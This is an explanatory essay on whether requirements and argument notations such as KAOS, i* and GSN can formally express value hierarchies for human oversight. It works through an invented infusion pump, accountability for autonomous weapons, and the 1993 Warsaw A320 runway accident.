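# Requirements and argument notations for expressing the values behind human oversight

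## Values, human control and requirements notations

Before building a system, engineers use requirements notations, languages that usually combine diagrams and logic, to write down what it has to achieve. Goal-oriented notations such as KAOS and i* start from a broad aim, such as giving patients the right dose, and break it into smaller aims until each can be assigned to a piece of software, a device or a person. Engineers use argument notations, of which GSN is the best known, to set out why anyone should believe that a system has some property, most often safety.

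Philosophers of technology draw a very similar tree, with a moral value such as privacy or accountability at the root and features that a designer can build at the leaves. If a goal notation could represent this tree, engineers could trace a line in a specification back to the value behind it, and perhaps have a computer check part of the path. Whether a goal notation can do this depends on what kind of link connects a value to a design feature, and on what people mean by expressing that link "formally".

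The matter is most urgent for systems that act on their own while people are supposed to stay in charge. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires human oversight, meaning that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies this duty from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I.

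### The values hierarchy

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed the values hierarchy in a 2013 chapter, *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, because nobody can design directly for something as general as welfare or privacy. The hierarchy has three levels, which van de Poel (2024) describes again in *Design for values*. Values, at the top, are the most general descriptions of what is morally desirable. Norms, in the middle, spell out what it means to pursue or respect a value in a particular context. Design requirements, at the bottom, are specific enough to guide the design work. Any level can have sublevels.

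Van de Poel's standard example is housing for laying hens. Farmers first adopted battery cages because they made eggs cheap, and the early requirements concerned things like eggs per hen and feed conversion. When animal welfare became a public concern, regulators needed to know what it required of a cage. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, answered that hens need living space, a nest to lay in, a perch, and somewhere to scratch and bathe in dust. Those needs became the norms, which governments then turned into concrete requirements. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture by van de Poel, gives two of these requirements, at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. An inspector can check both with a tape measure, but measuring the cage can't settle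 whether 450 cm², roughly three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, is enough room for a hen to fare well.

Van de Poel calls moving down the tree "specification". It requires knowledge of the field (the norm about dust baths depended on ethologists' work), and two competent teams can specify the same value differently. To move up, designers start from a requirement and ask what they want it for. Someone who keeps asking can reconstruct the norms and values behind a design whose makers never wrote them down. In practice, designers move in both directions and revise as they go.

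Designers must first choose what the value means in general, a step van de Poel calls conceptualisation. Privacy may mean that information about a person stays secret, that the person controls who gets it, or that it flows only where the norms of a setting allow, so that a doctor may see medical data and an employer may not. A health app designed for secrecy should collect as little data as possible, while one designed for control needs an interface where users decide what to share and a database that records their decisions. The Delft Design for Values Institute criticises the usual three-level picture for leaving this choice out and proposes a fourth level for it. That seems right, and it applies to human oversight too. "Responsibility" is at least as ambiguous as "privacy", and a tree with only the word at its root doesn't show which meaning its makers had in mind.

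The upward link, in which people adopt a lower element *for the sake of* a higher one, is the part that a formal notation would have to capture. It is loose by design. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, follow van de Poel in listing four more specific relations that it can stand for:

- the lower element is a means to the higher one;
- the lower element is a goal, and achieving it contributes to achieving the higher one;
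- the lower element enables the higher one without itself contributing to it directly;
- the lower element removes an obstacle to the higher one.

If designers want A for the sake of B, they do not want B for the sake of A, and the chain of such links ends at values that people pursue for their own sake. But these links are not deductions. Aizenberg and van den Hoven explain that stakeholders in one context may take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. In another context, the same three norms could be insufficient or irrelevant, and even in the first, someone may reject this breakdown of privacy without making a logical error.

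Van de Poel's 2013 chapter offers two tests rather than a proof. Each norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together should be a sufficient response. Both tests require judgement, and people who apply them carefully can still produce different trees. Even a value that everyone accepts does not justify a requirement if one of the steps between them is a poor specification.

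Van de Poel thinks the method is useful even when disagreement remains. The tree helps people find out whether they differ over what a value means, over a norm, or only over a number. They may also find that they accept the same requirements while holding different views of the values. Someone in the lecture audience asked whether a person who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question is morally important but said that his approach does not cover it.

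Designers can apply the tree to AI without changing its structure. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* starts with the value of nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), uses two existing "AI for social good" principles as norms, and derives technical requirements from them. The paper presents the result as one example among many, because no route from value to requirement is exclusive or exhaustive.

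### An invented example: the infusion pump

Suppose an infusion pump adjusts a patient's drug dose by itself. The hospital values *human responsibility for treatment* and specifies this value with the norm that *no large dose change happens without a nurse's informed approval*. Three design requirements put the norm into practice. The pump must show the reason for a proposed change, wait for approval, and log the approval.

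This tree contains links of different kinds. Waiting is a means to the norm in a strong sense, because a pump that cannot act before a nurse approves will never make a large change without approval. Showing the reason only enables the norm, because a nurse can approve the change without reading the screen, and that approval would not be informed. The log does little for the norm as it stands, since recording approved doses does not prevent unapproved ones. It serves the value more directly, by letting the hospital establish afterwards who approved what. Someone who asked "for the sake of what?" about the log might well conclude that the tree lacks a second norm, about answering for a decision once it is made.

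The example's wording also contains implicit judgements. Somebody has to decide what counts as a large change, and a cautious ward may set a different threshold from a busy one. Somebody also decided that a nurse's approval was enough, without a doctor's. The whole tree assumes that informed approval is the right way to keep people responsible for treatment, and a critic could dispute that assumption while accepting everything below it.

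### Tracking and tracing

Norms about approval are one way to specify human control, but philosophers have also tried to define such control in general. The demand for "meaningful human control" arose in the debate about autonomous weapons and won wide support among governments and scholars before anybody had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, present one as a set of design requirements. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people control an action when the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. From each half of that account, they derive a necessary condition on machines.

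The *tracking condition* comes from the half about reasons. A system under meaningful human control should "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" and to the relevant facts in its environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this idea of responsiveness from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If the reasons or the facts had been different, a responsive system would have behaved differently to match. Success in the cases that actually occur is therefore weak evidence of responsiveness. They cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

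The condition leaves open whose reasons count. They may be the operator's, a designer's, a legislator's or a policy-maker's, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this has to be settled case by case. Two people can accept the condition and still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which reasons matter. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee decent conduct. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has the weapon under meaningful human control, and is culpable for that reason.

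The *tracing condition* comes from the half about ownership. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who meets two demands:

- this person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
- this person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects.

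The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver who crashes while drunk is in no state to act responsibly, but we trace the responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink. With complex machines, we may trace it back to another person. A pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if the pilot could not have known of a fault, one of them may be responsible.

A name on a form therefore does not satisfy the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that military procedures alone would be enough, since a commander may be formally responsible for a weapon without being trained to understand it. Similarly, suppose a nurse on a night shift approves a large change proposed by the pump but has never learned how it arrives at its proposals. Her name is in the log, but she does not satisfy the condition. Tracing then holds for the system only if someone else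 in the chain, perhaps a designer or the head of the ward, has the understanding she lacks.

In van de Poel's terms, both conditions are norms. They say what it means to respect the value of human control, but they still need specification before an engineer can build anything. It is harder to work out what a notation would need in order to express these conditions than to state them.

### Requirements, domain properties and assumptions

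Engineers have their own vocabulary for the lower part of the tree. The textbook chapter *What are requirements?* divides the description of a problem into requirements (things in the world we would like to achieve), domain properties (things that are true of the world anyway) and specifications (descriptions of what the new system should do). Much of this goes back to a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". According to the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, Zave and Jackson separate the *machine*, the computer-based system that engineers will build, from the *environment*, the part of the real world that matters to the project. They use the indicative mood to describe how the environment is and the optative mood to describe how people wish it to be. The engineer's task is to find a specification which, together with the domain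 properties, guarantees the requirement.

For the pump, a useful domain property is that a drug can't easily be removed from the bloodstream, whatever the software does. This is why approval has to come before a dose change. If a change were fully reversible, a hospital might settle for letting nurses veto it afterwards.

In goal models, the graphs that analysts draw in notations like KAOS, "requirement" has a narrower meaning. Analysts split goals until each one can be assigned to a single agent. A lowest-level goal assigned to the software, such as the pump waiting for approval, is a *requirement*. One assigned to a person or device in the environment, such as the nurse reading the reason before she approves, is an *assumption*, because the software cannot enforce it. People can fail to meet an assumption, since the nurse may be tired or may have seen forty such messages since midnight,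 but a domain property, such as the drug's pharmacology, holds regardless of what they do.

The philosophers' "design requirement" is wider than this. Aizenberg and van den Hoven stress that design requirements can be social as well as technical, and can include an organisation's practices. A rule that every nurse on the ward must train on the pump would be a design requirement for them but an assumption in a goal model. Human oversight tends to depend on both the system and the people who use it. Article 14 lets a provider meet its duty through measures it builds into the system, measures it identifies for the deployer to carry out, or both. It also says overseers should be able to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the machine, which software cannot do for them.

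### KAOS, i* and GSN

Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues at the universities of Louvain and Oregon began developing KAOS in about 1990. Analysts use it to break a goal into subgoals that, together with domain properties, logically guarantee the goal. They also use it to assign the smallest goals to agents and to look for conditions under which a goal would fail. KAOS is the most formal of the three because analysts can write goals in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually".

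Eric Yu introduced i* (pronounced "i star") in his 1995 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. Yu wanted to model the situation before anyone has decided what software to build: who the actors are, what each wants, and what each relies on others to provide. The notation can also represent goals that have no clear-cut test of satisfaction, which are common when the subject is a value.

Researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, and Tim Kelly's doctoral work there gave it much of its present form. Safety engineers use it to draw assurance cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. The word "goal" can be misleading because in GSN it means a claim to support, while in KAOS and i* it means a state of affairs to bring about.

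### Three senses of "formally encode"

Asking whether these notations can formally encode a values hierarchy could mean any of three things, and the answers may differ.

The most modest is *recording the link*. An analyst draws an arrow from "wait for approval" to the norm, labels it "for the sake of", and stores it in a tool. This is useful because an engineer who wants to remove the waiting step years later can look up why it is there. A program can also check the stored graph for requirements that lead to no value, or for circles of arrows where there should be none. These checks cover only the shape of the graph, so an arrow from "log the approval" to "patient comfort" would pass them all.

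A stronger sense is *giving the link a defined meaning*, so that there are stated conditions under which it holds and under which it does not. For part of the pump's norm this is easy. Let *c* be a dose change, and let *t* and *t′* be moments in time:

for every *c* and *t*: if *c* is large and the pump carries out *c* at *t*, then there is a *t′* earlier than *t* at which a nurse approves *c*.

With this formula, we can define "waiting for approval serves the norm" precisely, to mean that the formula is true in every possible run of a pump that waits. This definition covers only the strictest form of one of the four relations listed above, the means. It does not define "enables" or the step from the norm up to responsibility.

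The third sense is *letting a machine check the link*. A model checker, a program that searches the possible states of a design for one that breaks a rule, can search a model of the pump for a run in which a large change precedes its approval. If the search is complete and finds no such run, the link holds for that model. This kind of checking requires a defined meaning, but that alone is not enough. An analyst could add "and the nurse understands the reason for *c*" to the formula without making its logic invalid, but nothing in the pump detects whether a nurse understands.

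Replacing understanding with something observable gives a machine something to check, for instance that the reason stayed on the screen for ten seconds before the nurse pressed the button. This replacement is a specification of "informed" in van de Poel's sense, and so leaves much room for disagreement. The check then tests how long the reason was displayed, not whether the nurse understood it.

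## Refinement and the step from value to norm

KAOS requires that subgoals and domain properties guarantee the parent goal. This rule works well for the lower part of the pump's tree. Between the norm and the value, it works only if somebody adds a moral premise, and no tool can check whether that premise is a good one.

### Goals as sets of behaviours

A KAOS goal stands for a set of behaviours. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier explain that a behaviour is a sequence of states of the whole system over time, including people and devices as well as software. One behaviour of the infusion pump might be a night in which it proposes four dose changes, a nurse approves three, and the pump carries out those three. The goal "no large change without approval" is the set of all behaviours in which the pump never makes a large change that nobody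 approved. A system satisfies a goal when every behaviour it can produce belongs to the set, as van Lamsweerde writes in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, so it fails the goal if it can produce even one behaviour outside the set, however unlikely.

Analysts define these sets in temporal logic. Four operators are enough for most goals:

- ◊T: T holds now or at some later moment.
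- □T: T holds now and at every later moment.
- T W N ("T unless N"): T holds until N does, or forever if N never does.
- C ⇒ T: at every moment, if C holds, then T holds. This is short for □(C → T).

Most goals then follow one of three patterns.

| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | C ⇒ ◊T | After an urgent call, a crew sets out |
| Maintain | C ⇒ T, or C ⇒ (T W N) | While a train moves, its doors stay closed |
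| Avoid | C ⇒ ¬T, or C ⇒ (¬T W N) | While one train is on a block of track, no other train is |

An Achieve goal needs a deadline. If the pump must only *eventually* carry out an approved change, it can put the change off forever, and no finite log will prove a breach. Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* therefore adds time limits, and its goal for London's ambulance service allows three minutes for mobilising a vehicle. A system can often satisfy Maintain and Avoid goals by doing nothing. The pump norm is a goal of this kind, and a pump that never changed a dose would satisfy it, so the hospital also needs an Achieve goal, for instance that the pump carries out every approved change within a minute.

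### When a refinement is correct

An AND-refinement links a goal to a set of subgoals that jointly support it. An OR-refinement links a goal to several such sets, any one of which is enough. The hospital could have the pump wait for a nurse's approval, or it could have nurses, rather than the pump, make large changes by hand. These options form an OR-refinement because they would be two different systems. A rule for the day shift and a rule for the night shift belong to one AND-refinement because the same pump has to satisfy both.

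Suppose an analyst proposes subgoals G₁, …, Gₙ for a goal G, and Dom is the set of domain properties. Van Lamsweerde counts the refinement as correct under three conditions:

1. *Entailment*: G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊨ G. Every behaviour that satisfies the subgoals and the domain properties also satisfies G.
2. *Consistency*: G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊭ false. At least one behaviour satisfies them all.
3. *Minimality*: without any one of the subgoals, the rest no longer entail G.

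The second condition matters because contradictory subgoals entail everything, including G. The third keeps out subgoals that do no work.

The first catches gaps that are easy to miss. In van Lamsweerde's running example, the goal is that a train on one block of track eventually reaches the next block. The analyst gives it two subgoals, that the signal for the next block eventually turns to "go" and that a train facing a "go" signal eventually moves on. These are not sufficient, because a tool found a history in which the train slips back to the previous block and so never faces the "go" signal from the block where it should be waiting. The analyst had left out a third subgoal, that the train stays on its block until it enters the next one.

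The tool uses a solver to search for a history, up to some maximum length, that satisfies all the subgoals but violates the goal. Finding one shows that the refinement is wrong, but if the solver finds none, a longer counterexample may still exist. Analysts who want a proof can use a theorem prover, which takes expertise, or pick a ready-made pattern. *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) introduced such patterns, which experts prove correct once and analysts then fill in with their own goals.

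Proofs of this kind also chain together. In *Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde describes working upwards from requirements and assumptions to a parent goal, then to its parent, until a high-level goal is shown to hold. He has found this helpful for showing decision makers how a system serves their organisation's aims. A designer with a values hierarchy would like to have such a chain leading up to accountability or responsibility.

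### HOW, WHY and where the questions stop

Analysts build the graph upward by asking WHY and downward by asking HOW. Van Lamsweerde demonstrates this in the 2001 survey *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, using a train control system for the San Francisco Bay Area. One goal in the source documents was that a train always keeps far enough behind the next train to stop if that train halts suddenly. Asking why leads up to the goal of avoiding collisions, and asking how leads down to subgoals. Van Lamsweerde (2003), in lecture slides with the same title, lists these as computing a safe acceleration, sending the command in time, receiving it and executing it.

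The WHY question resembles van de Poel's "for the sake of what?", but in KAOS it need not lead up to a value. The analyst stops at the boundary of the system, where the system's agents could not by themselves satisfy the next goal up. Human responsibility for treatment probably lies beyond the boundary of a system consisting of a pump and a ward, since it also depends on medical boards, courts and what families can find out. An analyst who followed the KAOS rule strictly would have to leave that responsibility out of the graph or enlarge the system to include all of these.

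The analyst stops refining goals downward when a single agent can take on each goal. For Letier and van Lamsweerde, this means that the agent can observe whatever the goal depends on, control whatever the goal constrains, and meet the goal without restricting itself more than the goal does. The last condition rules out cases like their example of a mine, where software that can't detect the water level could make sure the drainage pump is on whenever the water is high by never turning it off. An infusion pump that can't detect whether a nurse has understood a change could likewise satisfy a norm about understanding by never making large changes.

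### The pump norm, formalised

The norm requires *informed* approval, so the parent goal is that the pump carries out a large change only if a nurse has understood and endorsed it. Since the pump can observe only a button press, the goal needs splitting between the pump and the nurse. For a dose change *c* and a nurse *n*, let

- Large(*c*) mean that *c* is a large change;
- Exec(*c*) mean that the pump is carrying out *c* at this moment;
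- Approved(*n*, *c*) mean that *n* has already approved *c*;
- Endorsed(*n*, *c*) mean that *n* has already understood and endorsed *c*.

The parent goal and its two subgoals, each for every *c* and *n*, are then:

- **Parent (G):** Exec(*c*) ∧ Large(*c*) ⇒ for some *n*, Endorsed(*n*, *c*)
- **Requirement on the pump (R):** Exec(*c*) ∧ Large(*c*) ⇒ for some *n*, Approved(*n*, *c*)
- **Assumption about the nurse (A):** Approved(*n*, *c*) ⇒ Endorsed(*n*, *c*)

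The proof that R and A entail G is short.

1. Take any behaviour that satisfies R and A, and any moment in it at which the pump is carrying out a large change *c*.
2. By R, some nurse has already approved *c*. Call her *n*.
3. A holds at every moment, so it holds at this one. Since *n* has approved *c*, she has understood and endorsed it.
4. So at this moment some nurse has understood and endorsed *c*, as G requires.
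5. The moment and the change were arbitrary, so G holds throughout the behaviour.

The other two conditions hold as well. R and A are consistent, because a nurse can read the reason for a change, agree with it and press the button before the pump acts. Both are also necessary. Without R, the pump could make a large change that nobody had approved without violating A, which covers only approved changes. Without A, a nurse could approve a change without reading it, and G would fail even though the pump had correctly waited for her.

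Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe a similar refinement for aircraft. A plane moving along the runway should be able to use reverse thrust, but the software can only sense whether the wheels are turning, not whether the plane is on the runway. The requirement is that turning wheels enable reverse thrust. The assumption is that a plane moving on the runway has turning wheels, which is false when it slides on water. As in the nurse example, the software acts on a stand-in for something it cannot observe. There, the assumption is false whenever the nurse approves a change she has not understood.

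A hospital example from Letier and van Lamsweerde looks even closer. A nurse should intervene when a patient's pulse becomes critical, so the monitor must raise an alarm and a nurse must respond to it. Anyone on the ward can see whether a nurse came to the bed, but endorsement isn't visible in that way, so the hospital would have to rely on indirect evidence for A, such as training records or questions to nurses after a shift. Van Lamsweerde writes in the 2001 survey that assumptions "will hopefully be satisfied" thanks to things like organisational norms and physical laws.

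The proof is still useful. If G ever fails on a ward where the pump meets R, it follows that a nurse approved something she did not understand or endorse, so an investigator would know where to look.

### The bridging premise

Let N be the norm, now formalised as G, and let V be the value for whose sake the hospital adopted it, human responsibility for treatment. The argument that KAOS cannot take the step from N to V on its own goes like this:

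1. Subgoals refine a goal only if, together with the domain properties, they entail it.
2. N does not entail V, even with all the facts about the drug, the pump and the ward.
3. So N does not refine V.
4. Adding the premise B, "if N holds, people are responsible for the treatment", repairs the entailment, since N and B together entail V.
5. B is a moral judgement. The proof uses it and gives no reason to believe it.

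The argument depends mostly on the second step. Suppose the pump makes thirty small increases overnight, each below the threshold for a large change. By morning the dose has doubled without anyone deciding that it should, and N has held all night. Someone who denies that people were responsible for that treatment may be wrong, but they are not contradicting themselves. The hospital could amend the norm to cover cumulative changes. A critic might then describe a ward where the manager has told nurses never to refuse the pump's proposals, and where the nurses understand each change and go along with it. After enough amendments, critics might run out of cases. That would be a discovery about responsibility, made by thinking about cases, that no theorem prover could have made.

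Values and KAOS goals are also different kinds of thing. In slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel defines values as properties that correspond to reasons for a positive response. These reasons are *pro tanto*, meaning that they count in favour of something but other reasons may outweigh them. A KAOS goal is a set of histories, and a history is either in the set or outside it. Someone therefore has to decide which histories respect the value before the logic can be applied. Softgoals can be met to a degree, so they do not require this decision, but they do not support entailment.

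The fourth step is almost too easy to complete. If we replace the norm with "the pump is green" and the premise with "if the pump is green, people are responsible for the treatment", the two together entail V, they are consistent, and neither is redundant. These are the three conditions for a correct refinement, so meeting them is no evidence that a bridging premise is good. Of van de Poel's two tests for norms, sufficiency resembles entailment, but nothing in KAOS corresponds to appropriateness, the test that the green pump fails.

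An analyst who writes B down anyway must decide what kind of statement it is. Neither the pump nor the nurse could carry it out, so it can't be a goal for either, which leaves domain properties. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's ambulance model uses a domain property to define "mobilised": the ambulance has a crew, and its destination is the incident. An analyst could define "responsible" the same way. But van Lamsweerde separates prescriptive statements, such as goals, from descriptive ones, such as domain properties, partly because stakeholders may negotiate and replace the first but must accept the second as they are. Calling B a domain property would therefore put it, like the drug's pharmacology, among the things that nobody on the project is supposed to dispute. The 2003 slides also allow domain hypotheses, such as that the railway tracks are in good condition. That label would be more accurate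 for B, although an inspector can check a track and could not check B in the same way.

Defenders of formalisation have a good reply, which is that people can dispute a premise when it is stated openly. Ilse Verdiesen (2024) argues in the doctoral thesis *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* that putting values into explicit formal rules helps people pinpoint the value judgements on which they disagree. An ordinary values hierarchy shows B only as an arrow, which people can accept without agreeing on what it means.

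The reply seems right to me only for premises small enough to argue with, and B as it stands merely restates the arrow. An analyst could split it:

- **B1:** whoever understands and endorses a change beforehand, and was free to refuse it, controls that change.
- **B2:** if somebody controls every large change, people are responsible for the treatment.

These are no longer enough to derive V from N. The proof also needs F, the assumption that nurses are free to refuse, which was missing from the tree. The critic with the thirty small increases now rejects B2, and the critic with the overbearing manager rejects F. The hospital can address the objection to F by changing its rules.

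Splitting must eventually end in premises that people accept because they find them convincing. Beauchamp (2003) notes in *The Nature of Applied Ethics* that principles such as respect for autonomy seem to need supplements like paradigm cases, empirical data and organisational experience before they can guide practice, and it is hard to say how to incorporate these. Beauchamp adds in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms* that using principles skilfully takes judgement. Some philosophers would object to the form of B1 and B2, which are general rules linking non-moral facts to moral conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out an argument that moral judgement must rest on such regularities, at least implicitly. Particularists reject this argument and would expect any bridging premise to have exceptions.

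### Specification and counts-as rules

Two existing accounts of how general norms relate to specific ones might seem to offer a better link than entailment. The first is Henry Richardson's, from his 1990 article "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems". Richardson thought ethicists relied too much on deducing verdicts from principles or weighing principles by intuition, and proposed making the principles more specific instead. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, calls this a highly acclaimed method for keeping ethical theories stable as people develop and apply them.

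For Richardson, one norm specifies another if everything that falls under the specific norm also falls under the general one, and if the specific norm adds relevant detail about who must act, when, how or by what means. For example, "nurses must decide on every large dose change" specifies "nurses must decide on every change of treatment". A program could check the first condition if the terms were defined. The relevance condition would exclude the green pump, but a person has to apply it.

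Specification also conflicts with KAOS refinement, which requires subgoals to be at least as demanding as their parent. The specific norm about large changes is less demanding than the general one, because a nurse who ignores small changes complies with the specific norm but breaks the general one. The step from general to specific would therefore fail the KAOS entailment test. Richardson can accept it because he thinks most general norms hold for the most part and not absolutely, so making one more specific may also narrow it. For him, the step is justified if it makes the whole set of norms people accept on reflection more coherent. A tool could search such a set for contradictions, but norms can be free of contradiction without supporting one another.

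The second account uses rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", which Verdiesen takes from the philosopher John Searle and suggests as one way to formalise values into norms. Searle used such rules to explain institutions. For example, certain pieces of paper count as money in a certain country. In a 2006 article, the logicians Davide Grossi, John-Jules Meyer and Frank Dignum analysed one sense of "counts as" in terms of classification, so that every X is a Y within C. On this reading, a counts-as rule is a bridging premise that holds only in C.

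Limiting a norm to a specific context is useful. Verdiesen notes that safety means something different for a military drone over an empty region than for 300 drones flying in formation over a football stadium, so a flying distance that counts as safe in the first setting may not in the second. Similarly, a hospital could accept a nurse's approval as sufficient in intensive care, where she has two patients, but not on a ward where she has twelve.

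Whether a counts-as rule is true depends on who has the authority to make it true. A hospital can make pressing a button after logging in count as approving a change within that hospital. It can also decide whom to discipline. But it cannot make a nurse morally responsible by writing a rule. If it could, the tracing condition's demand for real understanding would be pointless.

Counts-as rules can also do harm lower in the tree. Suppose the hospital replaces assumption A with the rule that approval *counts as* understanding and endorsement. The proof of G still holds, but inattention can no longer show A to be false. On the classification reading, rules within one context also chain. If a button press counts as approval, approval as endorsement, and endorsement as taking responsibility, then a button press counts as taking responsibility, a rule the hospital might never have adopted if someone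 had proposed it directly.

### Accountability for autonomous weapons

Verdiesen's own values hierarchy provides a published test case. Its top value is accountability for what an autonomous weapon does, and two norms specify it: transparency of decision-making and insight into the algorithm. Each norm leads to three design requirements. For transparency, the weapon should visualise its decision tree, show the variables behind its decisions (such as expected collateral damage in different attack scenarios) and present its sensor data, for example images of the site. For insight, it should have a screen for viewing information, present its algorithm in a form people can read, and let an independent party download the changes the algorithm has made through learning.

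Verdiesen's thesis supplies a definition for testing whether a weapon could have all six features while accountability fails. It quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A weapon with all six features might strike a convoy of civilians. Its decision tree, variables and images would be visible to anyone who looks, and its software would be ready to download.

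| Part of Bovens's definition | What the six features supply | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The actor must explain and justify | Material for an explanation | A person who has this duty |
| The forum can ask questions | Records to ask about | A forum with access to the people involved |
| The forum can pass judgement | Evidence about damage and targets | The authority to judge |
| The actor may face consequences | Nothing | Any power to impose them |

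So in the imagined case, the weapon meets every requirement even though no commander has to answer for the strike and no court has jurisdiction. Verdiesen mentions a United Nations war tribunal as an example of an independent party that might study the downloads, but the hierarchy does not require such a tribunal to exist.

Verdiesen states in her thesis that the relation between the levels is not deductive, and she uses the hierarchy only for "orientation, inspiration and direction". She follows a warning from Peter Kroes and van de Poel that nobody can measure values objectively, because turning a value into something measurable takes further value judgements. The thesis then develops an oversight framework with social and governance layers as well as a technical one. It would be a mistake for a manufacturer to treat the six features as a checklist and declare its weapon accountable on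 that basis.

An analyst could repair the tree by adding norms for the missing parts: a named commander must answer for each strike, an independent forum can obtain the records and question that commander, and the forum can impose a sanction if it finds fault. With Bovens's definition as the bridging premise, these norms come close to entailing accountability. The definition is a much better premise than "transparency suffices for accountability" because it lists the parts of accountability, and critics can examine each one. The analyst now makes the moral judgement when choosing the definition. Verdiesen also describes a broader sense, accountability as a virtue, which includes fairness, responsiveness and integrity. A commander could satisfy the forum at every hearing and still have little of these qualities.

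Even Bovens's definition loses some of its meaning when expressed in KAOS. Each history satisfies or violates a KAOS goal on its own, while "the actor *may* face consequences" is about what else could have happened. The closest goal an analyst could write is that whenever the forum finds fault, a sanction follows within, say, a year. A forum that found fault but decided, for good reasons, to be lenient would violate that goal, even though it had held the commander to account.

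## Obstacles and the failure of oversight

The proof about the infusion pump rests on assumption A, that a nurse who approves a change has understood and endorsed it. On a real ward, A will sometimes be false, and a model that contains only goals doesn't show when or why. KAOS analysts look for the reasons using obstacle analysis, which is good at revealing how human oversight can fail even when the software works correctly, but can't be used to judge whether the goal under analysis was worth having.

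### What counts as an obstacle

First drafts of goals tend to be too ideal, as van Lamsweerde and Letier point out. Analysts write that reviewers return their reports within four weeks, and forget that some reviewers will misremember the deadline. Colin Potts had introduced obstacles informally in 1995, and van Lamsweerde and Letier gave them a logical definition. If G is a goal and Dom the set of domain properties, a statement O is an obstacle to G under two conditions:

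1. *Obstruction*: O, Dom ⊨ ¬G. Whenever O holds in this domain, G is violated.
2. *Domain-consistency*: O, Dom ⊭ false. Nothing known about the domain rules O out.

The consistency condition excludes impossible mishaps. Suppose a device must sound an alarm if the pressure drops too low while the device is running. The alarm's silence during startup is not an obstacle to this goal if the device can't be starting up and running at the same time.

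A set of obstacles O₁, …, Oₙ is *domain-complete* for G if ¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G. In words, the goal is satisfied if none of the listed obstacles ever occurs.

Analysts can derive obstacles from the goal itself. For a goal of the form C ⇒ T, the procedure is:

1. Negate the goal. This gives ◊(C ∧ ¬T): at some moment C holds and T does not.
2. Find something that T requires, in the form of a domain property T ⇒ N.
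3. Replace ¬T with ¬N. Since T cannot hold without N, ◊(C ∧ ¬N) is enough to violate the goal.

The analyst then repeats this with anything else T requires, or with whatever N requires, and checks that each candidate obstacle could happen. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from the lowest-level goals, because an obstacle to a very general goal is usually too general to do anything about.

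### The runway at Warsaw

Their reverse-thrust example assumes that a plane moving on the runway has turning wheels. The negation is ◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning). Wheels turn only if they are out, only if nothing blocks them, and only if the plane isn't aquaplaning, which means sliding on a film of water. Each of these properties yields an obstacle, for instance:

◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ Aquaplaning)

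The three obstacles form a complete set only if Dom also includes the property that a moving plane's wheels turn when they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. Otherwise, the analyst has to look for more obstacles.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier took the example from a 1995 book by Michael Jackson, who based it on a real incident. The example closely resembles the landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online, traces the landing second by second.

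| Time (UTC) | Distance along the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | The right landing gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | The crew sets the reverser levers to full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | The left landing gear touches down and the lock releases |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | The reversers reach full action |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | The plane leaves the runway at 72 knots |

Three seconds later the plane hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

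The software allowed reverse thrust only when the plane's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears. This lock guards against reverse thrust in the air, which can make a plane uncontrollable. But this plane had come in fast and banked to the right against a crosswind, so it first touched down on one side. The crew's command for full reverse thrust had no effect for five seconds, while the plane used up more than 400 metres of runway. The reversers then took another five seconds to reach full effect. According to the report, the crew could not override the lock even in an emergency.

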